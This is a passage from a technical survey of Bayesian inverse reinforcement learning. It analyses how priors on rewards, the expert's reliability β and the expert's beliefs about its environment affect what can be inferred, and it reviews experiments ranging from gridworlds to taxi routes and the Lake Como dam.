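Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this with a Dirichlet prior on the reward, which requires the rewards of all states to be non-negative and sum to 1. If (w, β) satisfies that constraint, (kw, β/k) doesn't for any k other than 1. They say this clearly separates the reward from β in the reward-first model, unlike the independent Beta priors of their single-expert sampler.

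The separation is incomplete, because the constraint fixes the sum of the rewards but not their spread. Take a chain of five states with rewards proportional to 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.167, 0, 0, 0 and 0.833. Averaging them with equal rewards of 0.2 gives 0.183, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.517, which also sum to 1. All the differences between states are now half as large, and the added constant doesn't affect behaviour, so doubling β gives exactly the same Boltzmann policy. In general, for n states and any κ between 0 and 1, these two pairs fit equally well:

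(w, β) and ( (1 − κ)w + κ/n, β/(1 − κ) )

The data can therefore set a minimum for β, reached when the lowest reward is zero, but no maximum. Along this line, the prior determines which values of β are more probable. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters below 1 favours rewards close to zero in some states, and hence a low β. With parameters above 1, it favours nearly equal rewards and hence a high β. An analyst who chooses these parameters only to describe the reward also unintentionally chooses a prior on how reliable the expert is.

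### Several experts

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also wanted to learn from many experts who may have different goals. They used a hierarchical prior, which takes advantage of what the experts have in common without assuming that they all have the same goal. Each expert m has a reward w_m drawn from a shared Dirichlet distribution and an inverse temperature β_m drawn from a shared Gamma distribution. The parameters of both distributions are unknown and have priors of their own.

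In practice, the hierarchy is useful because it sets the strength of the prior from the experts' data. Suppose the scale is fixed and the estimated standard deviation of log β between experts is 0.5, so that λ = 4. For the expert who takes the better of two actions 88% of the time, the group average then has 49% of the weight in the estimate of log β after 10 choices and 9% after 100. If the experts were more alike, λ would be larger and the group average would have more weight. However, the hierarchy can't fix the scale, which remains ambiguous for the group as a whole.

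Their simplest algorithm draws the shared parameters, then a reward and a β for each expert, and weights the whole draw by the product of the experts' likelihoods. It scales badly with the number of experts, because if a draw has a one in ten chance of suiting any one expert, it suits all of 20 experts only once in 10²⁰ attempts. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which moves gradually from one good draw to the next, scales better.

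### The chain and the random tasks

The comparison between policy first and reward first used the five-state chain with γ = 0.95. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning algorithm that explored at random 1% of the time, so it was not a Boltzmann agent. Both models used a Dirichlet prior on rewards and simple Monte Carlo sampling.

With long demonstrations, the policy-first model was much more efficient. It consistently did better than an imitator of the demonstrator, while the reward-first model approached a good answer slowly. But each policy-first sample took longer to process, by a constant factor, because of the loss matrix.

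This result reflects the samplers more than the priors. The policy-first sampler draws from a posterior that already fits the demonstrations, whereas the reward-first sampler draws rewards and values of β from their priors, whether or not they fit. The range of values that fit narrows in proportion to 1/√n for each identified quantity. The chain has at most four such quantities, so a demonstration 100 times as long makes a useful draw up to about 10,000 times rarer. A gradient-based sampler could avoid this without changing either prior.

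Another experiment on the chain fixed the total number of demonstrations at 10 and varied the number of tasks they came from. The hierarchical reward-first model's advantage over the imitator grew as the number of tasks rose from 1 to 10.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested only the reward-first model on the random tasks, so these results don't show whether an optimality prior works outside the chain. They drew task rewards from a hierarchical Dirichlet model and simulated Boltzmann experts with β between 2 and 8, who gave one demonstration of 50 steps per task. Over 100 runs with 20 tasks, their single-reward sampler found better policies than the demonstrators', and the hierarchical version found better ones still. The gap between the two samplers widened as they added tasks, because the single-reward sampler assumed that all demonstrators had the same reward function. The simulation matched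 the hierarchical model's assumptions almost exactly, so this is close to a best case for that model.

### When the dynamics are unknown

Computing the loss matrix requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) wanted to avoid both in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*. They replaced sampling with MAP estimation and derived one method from each ordering of the prior.

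Their reward-first method approximates action values as Q(s,a) = u·x(s,a), where x is a vector of value features and u a vector of value weights. Along the recorded trajectories, the value of each step should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Least-squares temporal difference learning chooses u so that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the features:

Σ_t x_t ( u·x_t − w·φ_t − γ u·x_{t+1} ) = 0

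Collecting terms gives Au = Zw, with A = Σ_t x_t(x_t − γx_{t+1})ᵀ and Z = Σ_t x_tφ_tᵀ. So u = Cw, where C = A⁻¹Z depends only on the demonstrations. Substituting this into the Boltzmann likelihood, with flat priors on w and β, gives the first objective:

maximise Σ_t [ β x_t·Cw − log Σ_a exp(β x(s_t,a)·Cw) ]

Tossou and Dimitrakakis treat these values as optimal, but the equation estimates the value of continuing with the expert's own policy. The two values are close only if the expert is good. The method also has to extrapolate to actions that the expert never took in a given state, so the choice of features matters.

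Their second method starts from the optimality model but drops the search over ε-optimal rewards. It puts the prior on the value weights and estimates them directly:

maximise Σ_t [ β x_t·u − log Σ_a exp(β x(s_t,a)·u) ]

This is ordinary logistic regression of the expert's actions on the value features. It contains no reward, no transitions and no ε.

For a fixed β, both objectives are concave, because each is a linear term minus a convex log-sum-exp term, so any local maximum is global. Because of the scale ambiguity, any positive β gives the same best fit, which is why Tossou and Dimitrakakis call β a free parameter. In practice, their "flat prior on β" does not model the expert's reliability.

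A prior on value weights also has a drawback when the environment changes, since the same values imply different rewards under different transitions. An extension of ValueWalk by Bajgar and colleagues avoids this by keeping the prior on the reward and sampling the unknown transition probabilities along with the values. Using a single estimate of the values can also make intervals less accurate. Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL, the fast variational alternative to ValueWalk that tracks only one set of values, in the same 100 grid worlds where QVIRL's 90% intervals were accurate. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states.

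### Blackjack, a grid and tic-tac-toe

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested the two methods with flat priors. They tuned the settings on a small set of demonstrations, then drew new demonstrations for each run.

| Task | Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, 201 states | Optimal player | 10 to 10,000 hands | 200 |
| 32 × 32 grid, 64 reward features | Optimal agent | 10 to 10,000 episodes of 8 steps | 10 |
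| Tic-tac-toe | Perfect defensive player against a random opponent | 10 to 10,000 games | 200 |

The rival methods all had access to the true dynamics, but in blackjack the reward-first method still did best, narrowly ahead of FIRL, which builds its own reward features out of simpler ones. Both new methods also took much less computing time than the others. On the grid, the value-weight method was slightly ahead of every rival when demonstrations were scarce, and FIRL was strong when they were plentiful. In tic-tac-toe, FIRL failed completely. The two new methods learned to draw against a perfect opponent and beat a random one more often than the demonstrator did.

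Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute that last result to allowing for a suboptimal expert. This is hard to reconcile with the value-weight method, whose objective includes neither ε nor the results of the games. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrator chose at random among all moves that were safe against perfect play. A learner that always picks the move with the highest fitted score would favour the kinds of move that are safe most often, and these may also be better at exploiting a random opponent's mistakes.

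### Why the informative priors did not help

Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried informative priors in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. The reward-first version had an exponential prior on β and a Dirichlet prior on the reward. The value-weight version had an exponential prior on 1/β and a Dirichlet prior on u with every parameter equal to ½, so its objective was

log P(D | u, β) − ½ Σ_i log u_i − 1/β, with u_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i u_i = 1

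Neither version improved on flat priors. The problems were no longer concave, so Tossou and Dimitrakakis had to use local search from random starting points, and they suggest that this difficulty may explain the result.

The exponential prior on 1/β is a reasonable substitute for the one on ε. When two actions differ in value by Δ, a Boltzmann expert loses Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)) on average, which is at most 0.28/β. Over a whole task with two actions per state, ε is therefore at most 0.28/(β(1 − γ)). A prior that favours a small 1/β thus also favours a nearly optimal expert.

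The term −1/β rises with β, so it favours sharper predictions, although Tossou and Dimitrakakis describe it as a penalty against overfitting. If some u explains every action of a flawless demonstrator, the likelihood also rises with β, and the best β is infinite. Treating the prior as a density over β would have added −2 log β to the objective and moved the prior's peak from infinity to ½. The exponential prior on β in the reward-first version does restrain the estimate, because it pulls β towards zero.

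The Dirichlet prior causes a more serious failure, because it leaves the objective without a maximum. As any u_i approaches zero, −½ log u_i grows without limit, while the likelihood at a fixed β stays finite. Larsson and Ugander prove in *A concave regularization technique for sparse mixture models* that a Dirichlet prior with parameters below 1 also leaves the MAP problem for topic models of text without a well-defined solution.

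With 10 episodes on the grid there are 80 choices among five actions, so a perfect fit improves the log-likelihood over random guessing by at most 129. Moving a single weight to 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic stores at full precision, gains 355 on the same scale. More random restarts would not have helped, because a search that fully maximized the objective would push weights to zero regardless of the demonstrations, and one that stopped early would return a point that depended on where it began.

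Larsson and Ugander add a small constant to each component inside the prior to keep the density finite. Setting the Dirichlet parameters to 1 would be simpler. Writing v = βu, so that β is the sum of the components of v, makes the likelihood and both exponential priors concave in v. The Dirichlet term is the only obstacle to concavity, and it becomes constant when its parameters are 1. With the exponential prior on β, the analyst would then maximise the likelihood minus a multiple of Σ_i v_i. That penalty still sets many weights to exactly zero, giving the sparsity that Tossou and Dimitrakakis wanted, and local search would find the global maximum.

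Even a well-posed version might have shown little in these three tasks. The demonstrators never made a mistake by their own standards, so there was no unreliability for a prior on β to describe. The scores measured only the value of the resulting policy, which does not depend on the scale of the weights. In tic-tac-toe, the learner also would have been unable to treat two of the opponent's marks in a row as bad, because the weights had to be non-negative.

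A correct informative prior can help when the optimisation works. In Choi and Kim's grids, the correct Gaussian prior reduced the error in w every time, and in their largest test, with 1,024 weights, it also cut the loss in value from 2.17 to 0.87. That prior was on the reward. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for a prior on ε, with experts whose true ε is known and a rate that varies from far too slow to far too fast.

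## Simulated experts: a prior on what the expert believes about its environment

A walker sets out for a café on 88% of mornings and stays at home on the others. The walker may value a visit at 2 and believe that the café is always open. They may instead value a visit at 4 and know that the café is open only half the time. Or they may value a visit at 2, know that the café is open only half the time, and value the walk itself at 1. In each case the walker expects setting out to be worth 2 more than staying at home, so a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that they set out on 88% of mornings.

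Rewards and beliefs can stand in for each other like this because they enter the value of an action as a sum. Write T̂ for the expert's internal model and T for the true transition probabilities. The expert acts on

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Wei and colleagues prove that any other internal model T̂′ explains the behaviour equally well if the analyst also changes the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ [ T̂′(s′|s,a) − T̂(s′|s,a) ] V(s′)

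The two changes cancel, so the action values and the policy stay the same. In the earlier example with 25 states and 5 actions, potential shaping leaves 25 dimensions undetermined. An internal model adds 3,000 more, because it has 24 free probabilities for each of the 125 state-action pairs.

### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to learn the reward weights, the internal model and the true transition probabilities from one set of demonstrations. They maximised

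Σ_t [ log π(a_t|s_t; w, T̂) + log T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ]

T̂ appears only in the first term, so in this general form only the expert's choices constrain its beliefs.

In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true probabilities, so that T̂ = T. The recorded transitions are then direct evidence about the expert's internal model, and the expert's choices are evidence about transitions that nobody recorded. For example, if a hiker always walks around a wood, it is probably difficult to walk through.

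The simulated expert crossed a grid based on a satellite photograph, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The joint method estimated two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. It predicted new demonstrations better than a method that estimated the transitions and then the reward, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. It also estimated the transitions more accurately, and its advantage carried over to a second photograph. However, none of these measures compared the estimated reward weights with the true ones. The expert also had no false beliefs, so the experiment did not test whether the method could detect them.

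### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known reward

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) gave their simulated experts false beliefs. In a 7 × 7 grid, they scrambled an expert's understanding of the controls, so it might press "left" and move down. An analyst who assumed the expert's beliefs were correct would conclude it wanted to go down.

Their method first has the expert perform tasks with known rewards. Each task i has its own action values Q_i, but all the tasks share one internal model. The program minimises

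−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ_s′ T̂(s′|s,a) [ R_i(s,a,s′) + γ V_i(s′) ]

The first term fits the expert's choices. The second, weighted by a constant ρ, penalises action values that violate the Bellman equation under T̂. The analyst then applies ordinary IRL to a new task, using the learned T̂ in place of T.

One known task is not enough to identify the expert's beliefs, because an internal model in which the expert's moves lead straight to the target would explain them. With several targets, this explanation would require the same move to lead to several places at once. Reddy and colleagues found that the learned beliefs became more accurate as they added tasks.

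They also tried a prior that ties the internal model to the real environment:

T̂(s′|s,a) = Σ_a′ f(a′|s,a) T(s′|s,a′)

Here f(a′|s,a) is the probability that an expert who takes action a means to take a′. The expert can therefore confuse one action with another but cannot imagine a move that no action produces. This prior helped when the expert confused the actions in the same way everywhere, but it had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square. It also rules out some plausible mistakes. Reddy and colleagues simulated another expert who believed that objects have no inertia, which no mixture of real moves could represent. They recovered this belief correctly with a more flexible model and 49 known tasks.

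Their test of reward learning compared three methods on an expert with scrambled controls. IRL that assumed the expert's beliefs were correct, which amounts to an infinitely strong prior on the truth, failed. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which learned the reward and the beliefs together without a prior on the beliefs, did only slightly better. It beat chance but did much worse than the third method, which first learned the beliefs from extra data on tasks with known rewards.

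Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with assigned landing sites. The internal model that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. A program used this model to infer where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take them there in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often with this help, so the model must have captured something about them. That may not have been their beliefs, because a player who understood the physics but reacted late might play in much the same way.

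### A prior that grows with the data

Wei and colleagues' 2023 method needs no tasks with known rewards, only the prior described earlier, whose strength λ expresses confidence in the expert's internal model. With η for the parameters of that model, the prior is

p(w, η) ∝ exp( λ Σ_t log T̂(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t; η) )

The sum covers the transitions in the demonstrations. The MAP estimate maximises the average, over the same data, of

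log π(a|s; w, η) + λ log T̂(s′|s,a; η)

The expert may believe anything about its environment when λ = 0, while a recorded transition counts as much as a recorded choice when λ = 1. Herman and colleagues used this equal weighting in their experiment. Wei and colleagues liken that method to λ = 0.001, which fits its general form but not the version tested.

Every new demonstration adds a term to this prior as well as to the likelihood, so, unlike an ordinary prior, it keeps its influence as demonstrations accumulate. A badly chosen λ can therefore cause an error that persists however much data the analyst collects.

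The gradient for w is the one derived earlier for the Boltzmann policy, except that the feature expectations come from the internal model instead of the real environment. For the beliefs, start with the response of an action's value:

∇_η Q(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^{t+1} Σ_s′ V(s′) ∇_η T̂(s′|s_t,a_t) ]

The average is over imagined trajectories that begin with action a in state s and then follow the policy π inside the internal model. Each demonstrated choice contributes

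∇_η Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇_η Q(s,b) + λ ∇_η log T̂(s′|s,a)

The first two terms make the expert's actions lead to better states in the internal model and the alternatives lead to worse ones. The last term pulls the beliefs towards the transitions that actually occurred. Without it, the analyst would tend to infer that the expert engages in wishful thinking.

### When λ makes a difference

The proof that a change of reward can cancel any change of beliefs also implies, though Wei and colleagues do not say so, that λ can affect the MAP estimate only if something restricts the reward or the search stops before it reaches the maximum. If the reward can take any value for every state and action, all internal models can fit the choices equally well. The best internal model is then the one that makes the recorded transitions most probable, whether λ is 0.001 or 10.

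Suppose the café was open on half the mornings when the walker went there, and the only reward is w, the value of a visit. The table shows the estimates with unlimited data, first with w free and then with w capped at 2.

| λ | Believed chance of opening, w free | Estimate of w, w free | Believed chance of opening, w ≤ 2 | Predicted share of walks, w ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 4 | 97% | 87% |
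| 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 62% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 4 | 51% | 73% |

If the walker is really an optimist who values a visit at 2, the estimate with w free is twice the true value at every λ in the table. Because of this error, the analyst predicts that the walker will still set out on 88% of mornings after learning how often the café opens, but the walker then sets out on only 73%.

With the cap, however, the analyst correctly infers optimism when λ is small. When λ is large, the model predicts too few walks, and the poor fit is a sign that the walker may not know how often the café opens. Knowledge about the reward can therefore make beliefs partly identifiable. This sign is reliable only if the cap is correct, because a well-informed walker who valued the café at 4 would produce the same poor fit.

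### Planning against the worst case

Wei and colleagues' main theoretical argument concerns large λ. It starts from the fact that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) when β = 1. Substituting the Bellman equation for Q and adding up the discounted terms along the expert's trajectories makes most of the values cancel, which leaves

E[ Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ] = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) ] − E[ V(s₀) ] + E[ Σ_t γ^{t+1} ( E_T̂[V(s′)] − E_T[V(s′)] ) ]

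The last term compares the value of the next state under the expert's beliefs with its value under the true probabilities. If ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and believed transitions where the expert acts, the size of this term is at most

γ R_max √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. A large λ makes ε small, given enough data, so the last term drops out. What remains is the reward the expert earned minus V(s₀), the value of the best policy inside the internal model. Maximising this difference means choosing beliefs that make V(s₀) as low as possible. The prior protects the transitions in the data, so the program can lower V(s₀) only by making unrecorded actions turn out badly.

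For example, suppose a driver always stays on the road. The data contain no off-road transitions, so the learned model predicts that leaving the road leads to low-reward states. A robot that plans with this model will stay on the road, where the model's predictions are accurate. This caution is useful in a robot that can't experiment, and it removes the need for a separate penalty on unfamiliar states. But the learned model isn't evidence of what the driver believes, because the driver may know that the field beside the road is passable and avoid it because of the mud.

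The formula is of little use for deciding how large λ must be. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, values can reach 100, and ε would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to guarantee that the dropped term stays below 1. The approximation therefore has to be justified by experiments.

### The gridworld test

In their first test, Wei and colleagues used an expert that crossed a 5 × 5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right, with γ = 0.7 and deterministic moves. For each value of λ, they trained one learner on 100 trajectories of 50 steps. For comparison, they also trained a two-stage learner that estimated the transitions first and then held them fixed. They expressed each reward as shares that sum to 1 across the squares, and in the true reward the goal's share was 1.

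| Learner | Share on the goal | Share on the goal and the two squares next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

All four learners gave the goal the highest reward, but with λ = 0.001, more than a fifth of the total reward went to two squares near the middle and lower left of the grid. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 10, nearly all of the reward was on or beside the goal. The reward in this test depended only on the square, so changing it could not offset every change in beliefs, and λ could affect the result.

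Wei and colleagues also drew 100 imagined journeys from each learned model. Diagonal moves were illegal in the real grid, but they were common in the journeys of the two-stage learner and the learner with λ = 0.001. They became rarer as λ rose, though Wei and colleagues give no counts. The two-stage learner's illegal moves were fairly random, while those at low λ tended to point towards the goal, as one would expect of a model that explains choices by wishful thinking.

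The rewards at λ = 0.5 and λ = 10 are almost identical, although the second prior is 20 times as strong. This is probably because the moves were deterministic. Once the internal model gives nearly all its probability to the transitions that occurred, their log probability is close to its maximum of zero, and a larger λ can barely raise it. In an environment with random transitions, the rewards might not level off so early.

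The two-stage learner also fitted the recorded transitions, but its reward was much more scattered. The improvement at high λ therefore seems to come from using the expert's choices to infer the transitions missing from the data.

### Robots in simulation

The second test used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to run or hop. Wei and colleagues combined three robots with three collections of recorded movements, for nine settings. They gave the learner 10 expert trajectories in each setting and repeated every run with five random seeds. They tested a general algorithm, BM-IRL, and a simpler one for large λ, RM-IRL, which uses the worst-case approximation.

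In six of the nine settings, at least one of the two methods outperformed all the rivals, and in two more, at least one came very close to the best. In the remaining setting, an earlier two-stage method that penalizes unfamiliar states was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that the recorded movements in that setting covered too little of the expert's behavior, which made the worst case too pessimistic.

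BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings but was less stable. During training, its performance could swing between near-optimal and mediocre. It estimates each gradient by comparing an imagined trajectory that begins with the expert's action with one that begins with the learner's own, which makes the signal weak and noisy. Wei and colleagues also attribute the instability to training the internal model at the same time. To reduce it, they kept the learner's policy more random by setting a minimum temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.001. This caps β at 10 instead of 1,000, so difficulty in estimating one of the expert's parameters affected what they could assume about another.

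The main comparison used a prior equivalent to λ = 100 throughout. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues say that this worked better than the equivalent of λ = 13, the setting in the software they had built on, and that too large a λ let the policy exploit errors in the model. The scores measured how well the robots moved, so they show that the method produces good policies, but not that it separates rewards from beliefs.

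The prior has to serve two purposes that conflict when the expert is mistaken. The analyst needs the expert's beliefs, including the false ones, to infer what the expert wants, but a robot needs the true transitions to plan well. A single internal model can do both only if the expert is right, as the simulated expert was in the gridworld, so the results at λ = 0.5 and 10 show the benefit of a strong prior that happens to be true. Wei and colleagues say their prior reduces the ambiguity between rewards and beliefs "to some extent", and leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

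### Experts who are wrong about the world

Other researchers have also tested experts with mistaken beliefs, but they fixed those beliefs in advance instead of using a prior of varying strength. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several biases, two of which distort the expert's internal model of its environment. Experts with an illusion of control raised every transition probability to a power n and rescaled the results, so a large n made likely outcomes seem certain. Optimistic experts overestimated the probability of outcomes they valued.

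The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. Chan and colleagues computed the exact posterior and scored it by the negative log probability of the true reward. Treating a biased expert as an unbiased Boltzmann agent with β = 10 could give a worse score than ignoring the demonstrations, because this score heavily penalises confident mistakes. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong degree often scored much better. A prior that allows for a plausible bias of unknown degree may therefore be more useful than one centred on the expert having accurate beliefs.

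When the analyst knew the bias exactly, some mistaken experts revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one did. In an icy grid, a rational expert moved away from a hole regardless of the rewards on either side of it. An optimistic expert took the risk and headed for the larger reward, so the analyst could tell which reward was larger.

Optimism also limits what can be learned about an expert's beliefs from known tasks. Reddy and colleagues assume that the expert uses one internal model for every task, but an optimist's beliefs change with what the current task rewards, so a model learned from one set of goals would be wrong for another.

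In 2022, Hong and colleagues found a more reassuring result for small errors. Besides the grid worlds described earlier, they simulated Lunar Lander pilots who misjudged how much acceleration a given engine power produces. The landing position was the only unknown in the reward, and the error in inferring it again grew less than proportionally with the gap between the assumed and actual behaviour.

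More recent work mostly uses different data or addresses a different question. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two earlier attempts to separate goals from false beliefs about transitions: a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers both from people's stated preferences, and Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated expert tries to cross a frozen lake with a plan that ignores slipping, and never reaches the goal. A learner that follows the expert's route but may deviate from it reaches the goal in 98.5% of episodes. However, this learner receives the reward directly, so it doesn't have to infer what the expert wanted. Villin and colleagues also allow for experts who are slightly wrong about the objective, provided that a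 nearby reward explains their behaviour. For the optimistic walker, that reward would be twice the true one.

No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to vary λ for an expert whose beliefs are known to be wrong. Reddy and colleagues' scrambled grid would suit this test because the true reward and the expert's actual beliefs are both known. The café example suggests that the result would depend on how tightly the analyst restricts the reward.

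*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating beliefs. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward directly. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, whatever mistakes the demonstrators make. But new demonstrators must make the same kinds of mistake as those in the training data. If a walker learns the café's opening hours after the training data were collected, the network will still predict rewards as if the walker were an optimist.

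## Data from people, where the true reward is unknown

A taxi driver's true reward can't be observed, so researchers who study people usually evaluate their estimates in one of three ways: they check whether the model predicts choices it was not trained on, whether the weights look plausible to someone who knows the field, or whether a machine trained on the recovered reward performs well.

A reward that predicts behaviour well can still have the wrong weights. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always reproduce observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to log π(a|s), the log of the probability that the expert chooses it. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction on 88% of trips because the left turn leads to a motorway, which is worth 2 more to them than the back streets on the right. The analyst's reward makes the left turn itself worth 2 more than the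 right turn and gives the motorway no value. As with the commuter's closed railway, the two rewards make different predictions only if the environment changes. If the motorway closes and both turns lead to back streets, the analyst's reward still predicts a left turn on 88% of trips.

Predictions can still expose a poor model of the expert, especially if the researchers know part of what the expert wanted. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to a target article. Their model lets players plan in larger chunks, for instance by heading for a general article first, which greatly improved its predictions of the players' goals. Because the game records the target, the researchers could test predictions of what players wanted as well as what they clicked. This is an easy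 case, though, because each player wants a single page and doesn't have to weigh competing features.

### Taxi drivers and a prior on β

Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same Gamma(1,1) prior on β as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, but found the peak of the joint posterior by gradient ascent and applied the method to real taxi trips. They also changed the prior on the reward. Each weight has a Gaussian prior whose mean and variance are unknown and have priors of their own. With the settings they chose, averaging over those unknowns gives

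p(w_i) ∝ (1 + w_i²/4)^(−3/2)

This is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which penalises large weights very little. Choi and Kim wanted to learn the prior from the data, but each weight has its own mean and variance, so the prior carries no information from one weight to another. The result is equivalent to a fixed prior with heavy tails.

The likelihood depends on w and β only through their product, so at the peak the two priors must balance along the unidentified direction. That requires

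β = Σ_i 3w_i² / (4 + w_i²)

The estimated β therefore depends on the size of the weights and cannot exceed three times the number of weights, regardless of the demonstrations. Comparing estimates of β between tasks with different numbers of features does not show which group of people was more reliable.

The prior on β can still improve the policy. Choi and Kim's 24 × 24 grid had 144 regions, about 43 of which carried a reward. The table shows how far the log prior must fall from its peak if fitting the demonstrations requires a βw of 10 or −10 for each of those 43.

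| β | Prior on the weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | Standard Gaussian | 2,150 |
| Fixed at 1 | Heavy-tailed | 210 |
| Gamma(1,1) prior | Standard Gaussian | 24 |
| Gamma(1,1) prior | Heavy-tailed | 22 |

A single β rescales all the weights, so letting it vary removes nearly all of the penalty. Choi and Kim compared only the first and last combinations, so their experiments do not show which change helped.

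They simulated two kinds of suboptimal expert in this grid. The first kind chose at random among actions whose value was within some margin of the best. With β fixed at 1, the learner lost the least value at an intermediate margin, as one would expect if β = 1 suits only one level of error. The hierarchical model did better than both the fixed-β model and maximum entropy IRL at every margin. The second kind of expert looked only a few steps ahead. The hierarchical model again did better than the fixed-β model, but no method found a better policy than the expert's. This fits the later finding by Ghosal and colleagues that a fitted β helps with short-sighted experts but doesn't fully correct for their bias.

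Choi and Kim's real data were 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, covering 4,335 miles on a network of 20,518 road segments. They treated the end of each trip as the driver's goal and assumed that all drivers shared one set of weights and one β. The features described the road (such as its type, speed limit and number of lanes) and the angle of each turn. They fitted the model on three quarters of the data at a time and predicted the rest. They measured the share of turns predicted correctly and the share of the distance on correctly predicted roads.

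The hierarchical model came first on these scores and the fixed-β model second. A crude rule that set each feature's reward according to how often the feature appeared in the training trips came third, ahead of maximum entropy IRL. Under this rule, a type of road could get a high reward just because the city has a lot of it. If a rule like that can predict routes well, accurate predictions are weak evidence about what drivers prefer.

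The accuracy scores may also be too coarse to compare priors. In Choi and Kim's simulations with suboptimal experts, the hierarchical model clearly reduced the value lost, but the share of wrongly predicted actions was too noisy to show the benefit. Value lost could not be calculated for the taxis because it requires the true reward. The features also left out traffic, so a driver who sensibly avoided a jam would have looked careless, and the estimate of β would have reflected that apparent carelessness.

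### The policy family as a prior

Σ-GIRL was applied to three sets of human data in 2021. The method starts by cloning a policy, so the analyst must first choose a policy family, and this choice acts as an infinitely strong prior on θ.

| People observed | Policy family | Reward features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 drivers in a motorway simulator, 5.5 hours in total | Neural network with 8 hidden units | Staying out of a free right-hand lane, changing lanes, distance to the car in front |
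| Twitter users, November 2018 to January 2019 | Neural network with two layers of 8 units | Popularity of retweeted posts, number of recent retweets, time since the last one |
| Operator of the Lake Como dam, 1946 to 2010 | Linear in five variables, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance | Unmet water demand, flood risk, drought risk |

For the drivers, the researchers chose the size of the network by how well it predicted lane changes. Simpler models predicted badly and larger ones were not much better. This is a sensible way to avoid too narrow a family of models, but the researchers introduced a bias in the cloning by repeating the examples of lane changes in the training data, because they were rare. If they repeated them ten times, a driver who changed lanes on 2% of occasions would appear to do so on 17%. This acts like a strong prior that people change lanes often. Their estimate of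 the Jacobian used a baseline that did not depend on the state, so some of this bias could have carried over to the reward weights.

The method sorted the drivers into four groups. The three drivers with the best style had a high weight on keeping right, some weight on distance and none on avoiding lane changes. The researchers explain the zero weight this way: a needless lane change already slows the car and leaves the right-hand lane empty. So these drivers may still have minded changing lanes.

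To check the weights, the researchers trained a controller on each group's reward. In three of the four groups, the controller earned the highest return on that reward. The group's own drivers came close, and the other drivers did much worse. This check is partly circular, because the method had put drivers into a group because its reward suited them. The researchers also found that a clone of one driver often failed to predict others in the same group. They take this as evidence that people with the same aims can behave differently, which would be a good reason to infer rewards. But groups that were too broad would produce the same result.

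The data in the Twitter study show which posts a user shared but not which ones they saw, so the researchers assumed that a user sees each post from a followed account with probability 0.01. A higher probability would treat more unshared posts as seen and rejected, making users look more selective. The researchers found three groups, which they describe as ordinary users, infrequent users and mostly commercial accounts. They based these descriptions on follower counts and on inspecting the accounts. This evidence supports the grouping more than the exact weights.

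The Lake Como operator has to store water for farms downstream without letting the lake flood the city of Como. For the whole period, the estimated weights were 0.47 on floods, 0.34 on unmet demand and 0.19 on drought. The researchers then let the weights change over time and settled on five periods, partly because that number was the easiest to interpret. From 1960 to 1988, demand had the largest weight, at 0.47. From 1989 to 2002, the weight on floods was 0.94. From 2003 to 2010, the weights were 0.59 on drought, 0.41 on demand and 0 on floods.

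These shifts match the lake's history, which includes a record flood in 1987 and severe droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But a record flood may change how an operator releases water by making them expect more floods rather than mind floods more, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. Rawat and Rust note that IRL methods without a model of the environment implicitly assume that people's beliefs about it are correct.

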